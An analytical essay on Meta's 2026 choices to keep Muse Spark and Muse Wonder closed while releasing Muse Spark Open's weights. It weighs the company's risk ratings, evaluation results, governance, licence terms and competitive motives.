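Muse Spark therefore passed one more task overall than a model anyone could already download, and one fewer in biology, the field Wang singled out. (One sentence in the safety report gives its biological score as 53%, which is impossible with 16 tasks.)

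The tests aren't precise enough to show which model was more dangerous. Experts disagreed about how to score the answers, and Meta left out a separate check for critical mistakes because the experts couldn't agree on what counted as one. Meta also used OSS Model A to grade every answer, including that model's own, which may have raised its score. The totals also don't fully reflect the quality of the answers, since a model passed a task whether it earned 51% or 95% of the points.

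Models with equal totals can also pass different tasks, in which case an attacker with both could do more than an attacker with either alone. Based on the more detailed scores, someone with both models would have had possibly enabling help on between 31 and 41 tasks, compared with 29 for the open model alone. Publishing Muse Spark would therefore have added between 2 and 12 tasks. Twelve would be a substantial increase, but Meta's published figures don't show where in that range the actual number falls.

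Meta also compared Muse Spark with named open models on tests of general scientific skill.

| Test | Muse Spark | Kimi K2.5 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting in molecular biology | 54.4% | 45.1% | 41.2% |
| Troubleshooting in virology | 49.7% | 41.6% | 26.1% |
| Practical knowledge of human pathogens | 55.7% | 53.8% | 44.9% |
| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | 87.3% | 79.5% | 64.7% |
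| Analysing DNA sequences with software | 97.3% | 94.2% | 75.5% |

Muse Spark was 11 to 24 points ahead of Llama 4 Maverick, one of Meta's last open models, published a year earlier. That gap gave Meta a good reason to reconsider release. But Muse Spark was only 2 to 9 points ahead of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which was already public. Kimi K2.5 refused just 21.2% of the harmful BioTIER questions, so someone refused by Meta's assistant could usually get an answer from Kimi without modifying the model.

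This makes the marginal-risk case for withholding Muse Spark fairly weak. The extra danger from publishing it would have come mainly from chemistry, where it did somewhat better, and from any tasks that other open models couldn't do. Meta would have needed to show that these mattered, and it doesn't try to in the safety report.

If Muse Spark can substantially help an attacker, the argument from absolute risk holds even if another published model can do the same. The other model doesn't make Muse Spark harmless, and its developer may have been wrong to publish it. Meta takes roughly this view in its revised framework, which leaves general-purpose AI out of the baseline. To refute the argument, a critic would have to show that the help itself is unimportant. A developer might also withhold a model to keep small increases in risk from adding up, or because hosting sites might later remove the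 other model.

However, Meta can't invoke an absolute standard for a model it wants to sell and then switch to marginal risk for a model it wants to publish. Any later open model with similar biological capabilities would need safeguards that still work after the model is downloaded, however strong competing open models had become. This requirement applies to the version of Muse Spark whose weights Meta released in October.

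### Who decides

The revised framework requires Wang, the chief AI officer, to approve deployment. He also runs the laboratory and oversees the testing and safeguards. He and the director of alignment and risk, whom he supervises, set a model's risk rating. In 2025 Meta had assigned the deployment decision to an unnamed "leadership team". Naming the people responsible makes it easier to hold them to account, but it also concentrates authority over the decision.

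Wang, who decided how dangerous Muse Spark was, had a strong career interest in launching it. Core Memory's *Meta's AI Chief On AI Beef, New Models And Life With Zuck* (2026) describes him as Zuckerberg's "rescue plan" for a company falling behind in AI, and *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) calls the launch a bellwether for Zuckerberg's multibillion-dollar AI push. Unnamed sources had earlier told Bloomberg that Wang favoured closed models, so he may also have preferred to keep Muse Spark closed before he assessed its risks.

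Meta rated Muse Spark high risk before safeguards and moderate after them, the only combination that let it release the product and also gave it a safety reason to withhold the weights. Under the framework, a moderate rating before safeguards would have given Meta no safety reason to withhold the weights, and a high rating after them would have prevented the launch.

The rating may still have been right. OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent as high-risk in biology nine months earlier, and Muse Spark was clearly competitive with newer models in that field. The outside consultants agreed the model could lower barriers, and Meta says its legal, policy, risk and compliance teams took part in a review that approved the ratings. Meta also didn't rate cybersecurity risk as high, which it could have done if it were only looking for an excuse.

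Meta describes other checks on Wang, including internal reviews of its risk management and oversight by the board of directors. Employees can report concerns in confidence, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation. But every report goes to Wang, as chief AI officer, along with the director of alignment and risk and the internal governance team, including any report that Wang misjudged a model.

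Independent reviewers would help more, especially if they could see the tests and publish their disagreements. In August 2026 Zuckerberg proposed independent boards to review the criteria for judging models' safety, according to This Week in Startups. A board that reviewed only the criteria could catch a threshold that Meta had set to suit itself, but it might not catch Meta interpreting one model's results too generously. A board would also help more in judging Meta's motives if it reviewed decisions to withhold weights as well as decisions to release them.

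### Would safety alone have been enough?

Commercial reasons were probably enough for Meta to keep Muse Spark closed. It's fairly likely that safety concerns would have been enough too, at least for a few months. A company following the revised framework couldn't have published a model with a high biological rating until it had tested safeguards against retraining, and Meta hadn't done that by April. Even under the 2025 framework, cautious managers might well have waited.

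The main doubt is whether Meta would have applied the rules so strictly if it had wanted to publish Muse Spark. It could reasonably have argued from its own test results that people could already download a model that did about as well. It might then have kept the old baseline, rated Muse Spark moderate and published it. Nobody outside Meta knows whether the people revising the framework discussed this. The safety explanation is considerably stronger if they adopted the new baseline before they knew how Muse Spark compared with open models. If they adopted it afterwards, with a closed product already planned, the stricter rule required Meta to give up very little at the time.

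## Meta opens Muse Spark and keeps Muse Wonder closed

Meta's stricter baseline became a constraint once the company wanted to release a Muse model's weights. On 15 October 2026, it released the weights of Muse Spark Open, a version of Muse Spark 1.2. Three days earlier, it had launched the stronger Muse Wonder as a closed model. Meta's estimate of how dangerous the Muse Spark models would be without safeguards had risen since April.

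| Date in 2026 | Model | What outsiders could get |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | Meta's products, and a private API preview |
| July | Muse Spark 1.1 | Meta's products and a paid API |
| By 10 August | Muse Spark 1.2 | Closed access only |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer | Weights, Apache 2.0 |
| Early September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed access only |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder | Paid API and a coding subscription |
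| 15 October | Muse Spark Open | Weights, with commercial restrictions |

### A second high-risk rating

Muse Spark 1.1 was the first version that outside developers in general could use through a paid API. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), dated 9 July, says the company's safety staff couldn't rule out high risk in chemical and biological weapons or in cybersecurity if the model ran without safeguards. Meta had already rated the chemical and biological risk high in April, but not the cybersecurity risk.

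Meta's cybersecurity rating for Muse Spark 1.1 looks cautious. The model solved 92.9% of the Cybench hacking challenges, up from 65.4% for the original Muse Spark, so Meta moved on to harder tests. On CyberGym, it reproduced 59% of the software flaws, compared with 81.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On ExploitGym, which requires turning a known flaw into a working attack, it completed only 5 of 869 tasks in two hours, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed 216. If Meta had only wanted to release the product, it could have argued that five attacks weren't much, but it chose the higher rating, which meant building and testing more safeguards before it could sell the model.

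The biology results changed less evenly. Muse Spark 1.1 did slightly worse than its predecessor at troubleshooting molecular biology experiments and somewhat better on practical knowledge of human pathogens. It gained most on a set of computational biology tasks, where the score rose from 39.2 to 55.2. Moonshot's open Kimi K2.5 scored 36 on the same tasks.

Meta concluded that its safeguards, including customer monitoring, reduced the risk to moderate in both areas. The monitoring wouldn't cover downloaded copies, and the 97.7% refusal rate on the BioTIER biology questions came from a system with extra safeguards around the model. The results therefore support selling access to Muse Spark 1.1 but provide little evidence that its weights would have been safe to publish.

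Meta ran some tests without the outer safeguards. In one, attackers tried to get the model to carry out harmful tasks using software tools and succeeded 3.4% of the time. This result is more relevant to an open release than results with those safeguards in place, but only for attackers who don't modify the model.

### The August essay and Muse Glimmer

On 10 August, Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that can run on a personal computer. It also promised an open version of Muse Spark 1.2, which it had launched without releasing the weights.

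Two days before the first Muse Spark came out, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) had already reported, citing unnamed sources, that Meta planned to open versions of its new models eventually. Meta first wanted to keep some pieces proprietary and make sure the models didn't "add new levels of safety risk", according to the sources. So Meta apparently had both a commercial and a safety condition before it closed Muse Spark. The safety condition sounds like marginal risk, but the framework Meta published a day after that report used a baseline that excluded other general-purpose AI.

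In *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay published the same day as Glimmer, Mark Zuckerberg argued for distributing AI widely. He called balance of power "the foundation of safety" and rejected the idea that AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power can make it safe. Chan (2026), in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, reports that Zuckerberg warned that if a few people, companies or governments controlled superintelligence, everyone else would be worse off. On this view, withholding weights can be dangerous too, which makes a closed flagship harder for Meta to justify.

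But much of the distribution Zuckerberg describes doesn't involve weights. He promises everyone a personal agent, free versions for billions of people, and an auction for those who want to pay for more computing power. Someone who uses an agent on Meta's servers can use a capable model without having a copy, and Meta can change or withdraw it. 虎嗅网's *扎克伯格发长文定义Meta的AI路线图* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the essay, points out that personal superintelligence needs so much infrastructure that it could make platforms even more concentrated. It also identifies a commercial purpose, since Meta already has the social networks, messaging apps and smart glasses through which people might use such an agent.

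The essay also had a political purpose. Zuckerberg wanted the United States to lower barriers for open models to help them compete with Chinese ones, according to Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). He also defended distillation, which the Trump administration had promised to stop Chinese companies from using on American models. Chan quotes him as saying it was important to protect the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe".

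Fortune reported that Meta had distilled Glimmer from Muse Spark. This let Meta give developers something useful while keeping the larger model's weights private. Small models are usually less capable, so Glimmer is weak evidence of how Meta would treat a model that was both valuable and dangerous.

Customers gave Meta another reason to return to open weights. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* argues that Meta was responding to businesses that faced surging costs for running AI and wanted control over their models. That would explain why Meta published Muse Spark 1.2 as well as Glimmer, which fits on a laptop, since many businesses need a stronger model.

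### What Meta did before the October release

Meta gave the open version of Muse Spark 1.2 additional safety training. In the model card, which Lambert quotes, the company says the training should make the model "more robust against misuse as a standalone model without system guardrails". It also recommends that people who deploy the model add their own guardrails. A hospital or a software company may well follow that recommendation, but someone who wants help with a weapon won't.

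Meta's April framework also requires it to consider attackers who retrain an open model, and the launch post for Muse Spark Open recommends a PyTorch tool that would let them do this. The important test is therefore what the model can do after someone has tried hard to undo its safety training.

Removing dangerous material before training would probably protect the weights for longer. Meta describes its extra work as post-training, which happens after a model has learned most of what it knows. Meta may also have filtered the original training data, because it had planned open versions since at least April, but the launch post doesn't mention any filtering.

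Meta reported that Muse Spark Open "met the thresholds our framework requires for release" and referred readers to the model card for detailed results. It also promised a full evaluation report "soon", but doesn't appear to have published it by early December. The launch post doesn't give the risk level before safeguards. That level was probably still high, because Meta couldn't rule out high risk in two areas for version 1.1, and version 1.2 was its successor.

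If so, either the safeguards had to survive retraining or Meta had to be using a looser standard than in April. Meta tested the model under the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, its third name for these rules in 20 months. If the new version went back to comparing models with what people could already download, the release would have been much easier to justify, because Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 were already public. Lambert ranks both above Muse Spark Open in general performance.

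That comparison would be a reasonable defence of the release. But similar reasoning would have supported publishing the original Muse Spark, so Meta would need to explain why other companies' models mattered in October but not in April.

The outside evidence is mostly about ability. According to Lambert, Muse Spark Open scored one point lower on Artificial Analysis's general index than the closed version 1.2. Lambert thinks version 1.3 is the wrong comparison, but many observers saw that the open model performed worse than 1.3 and thought the safety training might have "broken" it. The one-point drop suggests that the training did little harm to ordinary work. It doesn't show whether the training removed any dangerous knowledge, because a general index might barely change if a model lost its knowledge of how to handle a few pathogens. The American and British government testing centres assessed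 Kimi K3's hacking skills before its weights were released, but there appears to be no comparable public assessment of Muse Spark Open.

虎嗅网's commentary presents Zuckerberg's August proposal for independent boards as a reply to worries about Meta's own concentration of power. Two months later, the launch post for Muse Spark Open described an evaluation under Meta's framework but mentioned no independent review of the decision to publish.

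### Wang's rule for the most capable models

*Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta hadn't said whether it would publish Muse Wonder's weights when the model launched on 12 October. Around the release of Muse Spark Open, Wang said that Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for reasons of "security and performance", but wants to keep offering good open models, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026), which paraphrases a Bloomberg report.

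The word "generally" leaves room for exceptions. Some retellings omit it, such as 新浪网's *Meta首席AI官汪滔：不会开源最强模型，但会继续发布优秀开源模型* (2026), whose headline says that Meta won't open its strongest models. "Performance" is also ambiguous, since Wang may have meant that more capable models are more dangerous, or that Meta wants to keep its best technology for itself.

Either way, whether Meta publishes a model depends on how it ranks against the company's other models. Under a risk threshold, the decision would depend instead on what the model can do and how well its safeguards work. The difference is easiest to see with four invented models, launched in order, and a threshold of 60 on an invented scale of danger.

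| Model | Danger | Under the rank rule | Under the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | Closed until B launches | Open at once |
| B | 55 | Closed until C launches | Open at once |
| C | 70 | Closed until D launches | Closed until safeguards bring it below 60 |
| D | 85 | Closed until its successor launches | Closed until safeguards bring it below 60 |

The rank rule keeps A and B closed even though they are below the threshold. It then allows the release of C as soon as D appears, even though C is as dangerous as before. If every new model is more dangerous than the last, a company following this rule alone will eventually publish models at any level of danger. Meta says it also applies thresholds, so Wang's rule may not work this way in practice.

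The rule still has a safety justification, since a company knows least about its newest model and can learn more by selling access before releasing the weights. Meta ran Muse Spark 1.2 as a closed model for at least two months before publishing its weights. This argument would be more convincing if Meta said what it learned in those two months, or what would have made it wait longer.

Moonshot's rule for hacking skills compares a model with other developers' best, whereas Wang's rule, as reported, compares Meta's models only with each other. Meta could therefore keep its best model closed even if that model were mediocre.

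Lambert places Muse Wonder behind only Claude Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks, at about the level of GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Meta says the Wonder models build on larger and stronger base models than Muse Spark 1.3, and that this helps them with unfamiliar tasks. The same ability might also help them with steps in an attack that nobody thought to test. Publishing Wonder in October would therefore probably have added more risk than publishing Muse Spark in April.

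That advantage over open models didn't last long. On 4 November, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which ranked above GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's general index at launch. Wonder may still be more dangerous in some areas, such as biology. But a developer relying on marginal risk would at least have had to reconsider, while one following the rank rule would have had no new reason to.

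Meta also had commercial reasons to keep Wonder closed. It sold the model through its API and its coding product, Muse Code, and reserved the more powerful Muse Wonder Full for Muse Code subscribers. It also planned to bring Wonder to its Muse assistant, starting with paying users. By the same-decision test, Meta would very probably have kept Wonder closed even without safety concerns. Safety concerns alone might also have been enough, but outsiders can't tell without seeing how Wonder's test results compare with a threshold for open release.

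Kitson reports that Zuckerberg suggested on the *Sources* podcast that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret. Meta sells access to Wonder, so the model isn't completely secret, but a worry about other companies having sole control of the strongest models also applies to Meta.

### What the Muse Spark Open license protects

Meta released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, the permissive license Mistral used for its first model. It wrote a new license, the Muse Model License, for Muse Spark Open. Lambert describes four main restrictions in the new license.

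| Subject | Muse Spark Open | Muse Glimmer | What the term mainly serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large companies | Separate agreement above $20 million in monthly revenue | No restriction | Income |
| Label | Products must display "Built with Muse" | Not required | Publicity |
| Acceptable use | Users must accept Meta's policy | No such policy | Safety and reputation |
| Outputs and derivatives | The other terms apply to these too | No restriction | Income and publicity |

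According to Lambert, the revenue clause counts monthly income from a company's entire business. Its limit of $20 million a month is equivalent to $240 million a year. Moonshot uses the same $20 million figure for companies that sell access to models, but counts revenue over twelve months, so its limit is a twelfth of Meta's.

Moonshot and Alibaba require separate agreements mainly from companies that sell access to models or compete with certain products, but Meta's clause, as Lambert summarises it, covers any company above the limit that deploys the model. A supermarket chain could therefore need Meta's agreement to put a small shopping assistant on its website, even if the assistant earned almost nothing. The license does allow internal research and applications.

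The terms on outputs are hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's defence of distillation, because Meta wants more freedom to learn from other companies' models than its own license clearly gives. A developer who trains a new model on Muse Spark Open's answers is learning from something it can observe, but Lambert warns that it can't be sure whether it can safely use those answers as training data. If the terms do apply, the new model might have to carry Meta's label, and a large company might need Meta's agreement to use it.

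The acceptable-use policy is the only one of these terms aimed at misuse. It could at least give Meta legal grounds to act against a business that openly sold a harmful version of the model. Glimmer's license has no such policy, but Glimmer is much smaller, so the omission doesn't suggest carelessness. The omission does mean that Meta added protections for its income and against misuse at the same time, when it released a model that was both more valuable and potentially more dangerous.

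Lambert calls complicated licenses an unnecessary risk for companies trying to win users back. He adds that almost nobody complies with labelling rules and that courts haven't tested this license. If Meta had only wanted to maximize developer adoption of Muse Spark Open, Apache 2.0 would have served it better. The revenue clause suggests that Meta still expected the model to have commercial value.

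### The limits of the European exemption

In *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*, Constantin (2026) says the open-source exemption in the EU's AI Act rewards Meta's split between open and closed models.

The exemption explains little about Wonder. It doesn't cover models with systemic risk, so opening a frontier model like Wonder would probably not have reduced Meta's paperwork. Meta also had reasons for keeping a flagship closed that didn't depend on EU rules.

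It's also doubtful that Muse Spark Open qualifies. The model may itself carry systemic risk, and its license denies large companies free commercial use, although the limit is based on revenue instead of number of users. Glimmer, which is small and has a standard open-source license, is a much better candidate.

Wrongly claiming the exemption would also be risky for Meta. Kitson notes that the European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. For Meta, that could be billions of dollars, far more than the cost of preparing the documents. If the exemption had been its main reason for publishing Muse Spark Open, Meta could have improved its chances of qualifying by using Apache 2.0 again, but it chose to protect its income instead.

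### Why Meta published version 1.2

Competition from China is the best-supported reason for Meta to publish some strong model. *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, and Challenges China* (Mousicos, 2026) says that Chinese developers have historically dominated the open-weight market. Lambert estimates that without Muse Spark Open and Beam, a new model from the American company Reflection, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. Zuckerberg cited Chinese competition in August, and in October Wang said that the centre of open-source AI should remain in the United States.

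Chinese competition probably made Meta keener to open its model rather than forcing it to. When Meta closed Muse Spark in April, Chinese developers already had good open models, and Meta was already planning to open later versions. Meta also makes most of its money from advertising, so it could have survived without an open model.

Competition doesn't explain why Meta chose version 1.2, since version 1.3 or Wonder would have competed more strongly. Version 1.2, published as Muse Spark Open, trailed GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 but was good enough to become the strongest American open model. Publishing it also cost Meta less. Version 1.3 had been on sale for about six weeks and Wonder had just replaced it as Meta's best model, so customers who wanted the best would still have to pay for it.

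Meta's pricing also limited what it could lose by opening the model. *Meta Sparks A Price War* describes version 1.1 as cheaper than its peers and points out that Meta can subsidise its models with advertising revenue. Zuckerberg complained that other laboratories' pricing had "very high margins". A company that earns a thin margin on each request loses less when other hosts take some of its customers. Meta still saw some value in the model, since it wrote a revenue clause, but exclusive sales of version 1.2 were probably no longer worth much.

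Wang's attitude to foreign developers fits this explanation. According to Kitson, he expected developers in China to use Muse Spark Open and thought it would be good if they adopted its core principles. In July 2025, Zuckerberg had worried that publishing very large models might mainly help competitors, but Meta apparently felt able to ignore that worry once it had a better model.

The evidence that safety work made the release possible is weaker, though not negligible. Meta spent time on extra safety training and gave up a little performance for it. If it was following its own framework, it couldn't have published the model without meeting the thresholds, so the work may well have been necessary. But Meta announced the release two months in advance and doesn't appear to have named a result that would have made it change its mind. The safety training may have determined when and in what form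 Meta published the weights, while competition and the arrival of stronger models explain why it wanted to publish them.

Meta's decision about Muse Spark 1.3 will be a further test of why it withholds models. The Next Web reported in September that Meta hadn't decided whether to publish the model's weights, while Wang was calling it competitive with Claude Fable 5.1. Muse Spark 1.3 stopped being Meta's best model when Wonder launched. If Meta publishes the weights after another launch or two, without a new explanation of why the model is safe, it will appear to have withheld them because the model was its strongest. If Meta keeps the weights closed because of a test result, even after the model has stopped earning much, that would be the strongest evidence so far that safety can decide what the company withholds.
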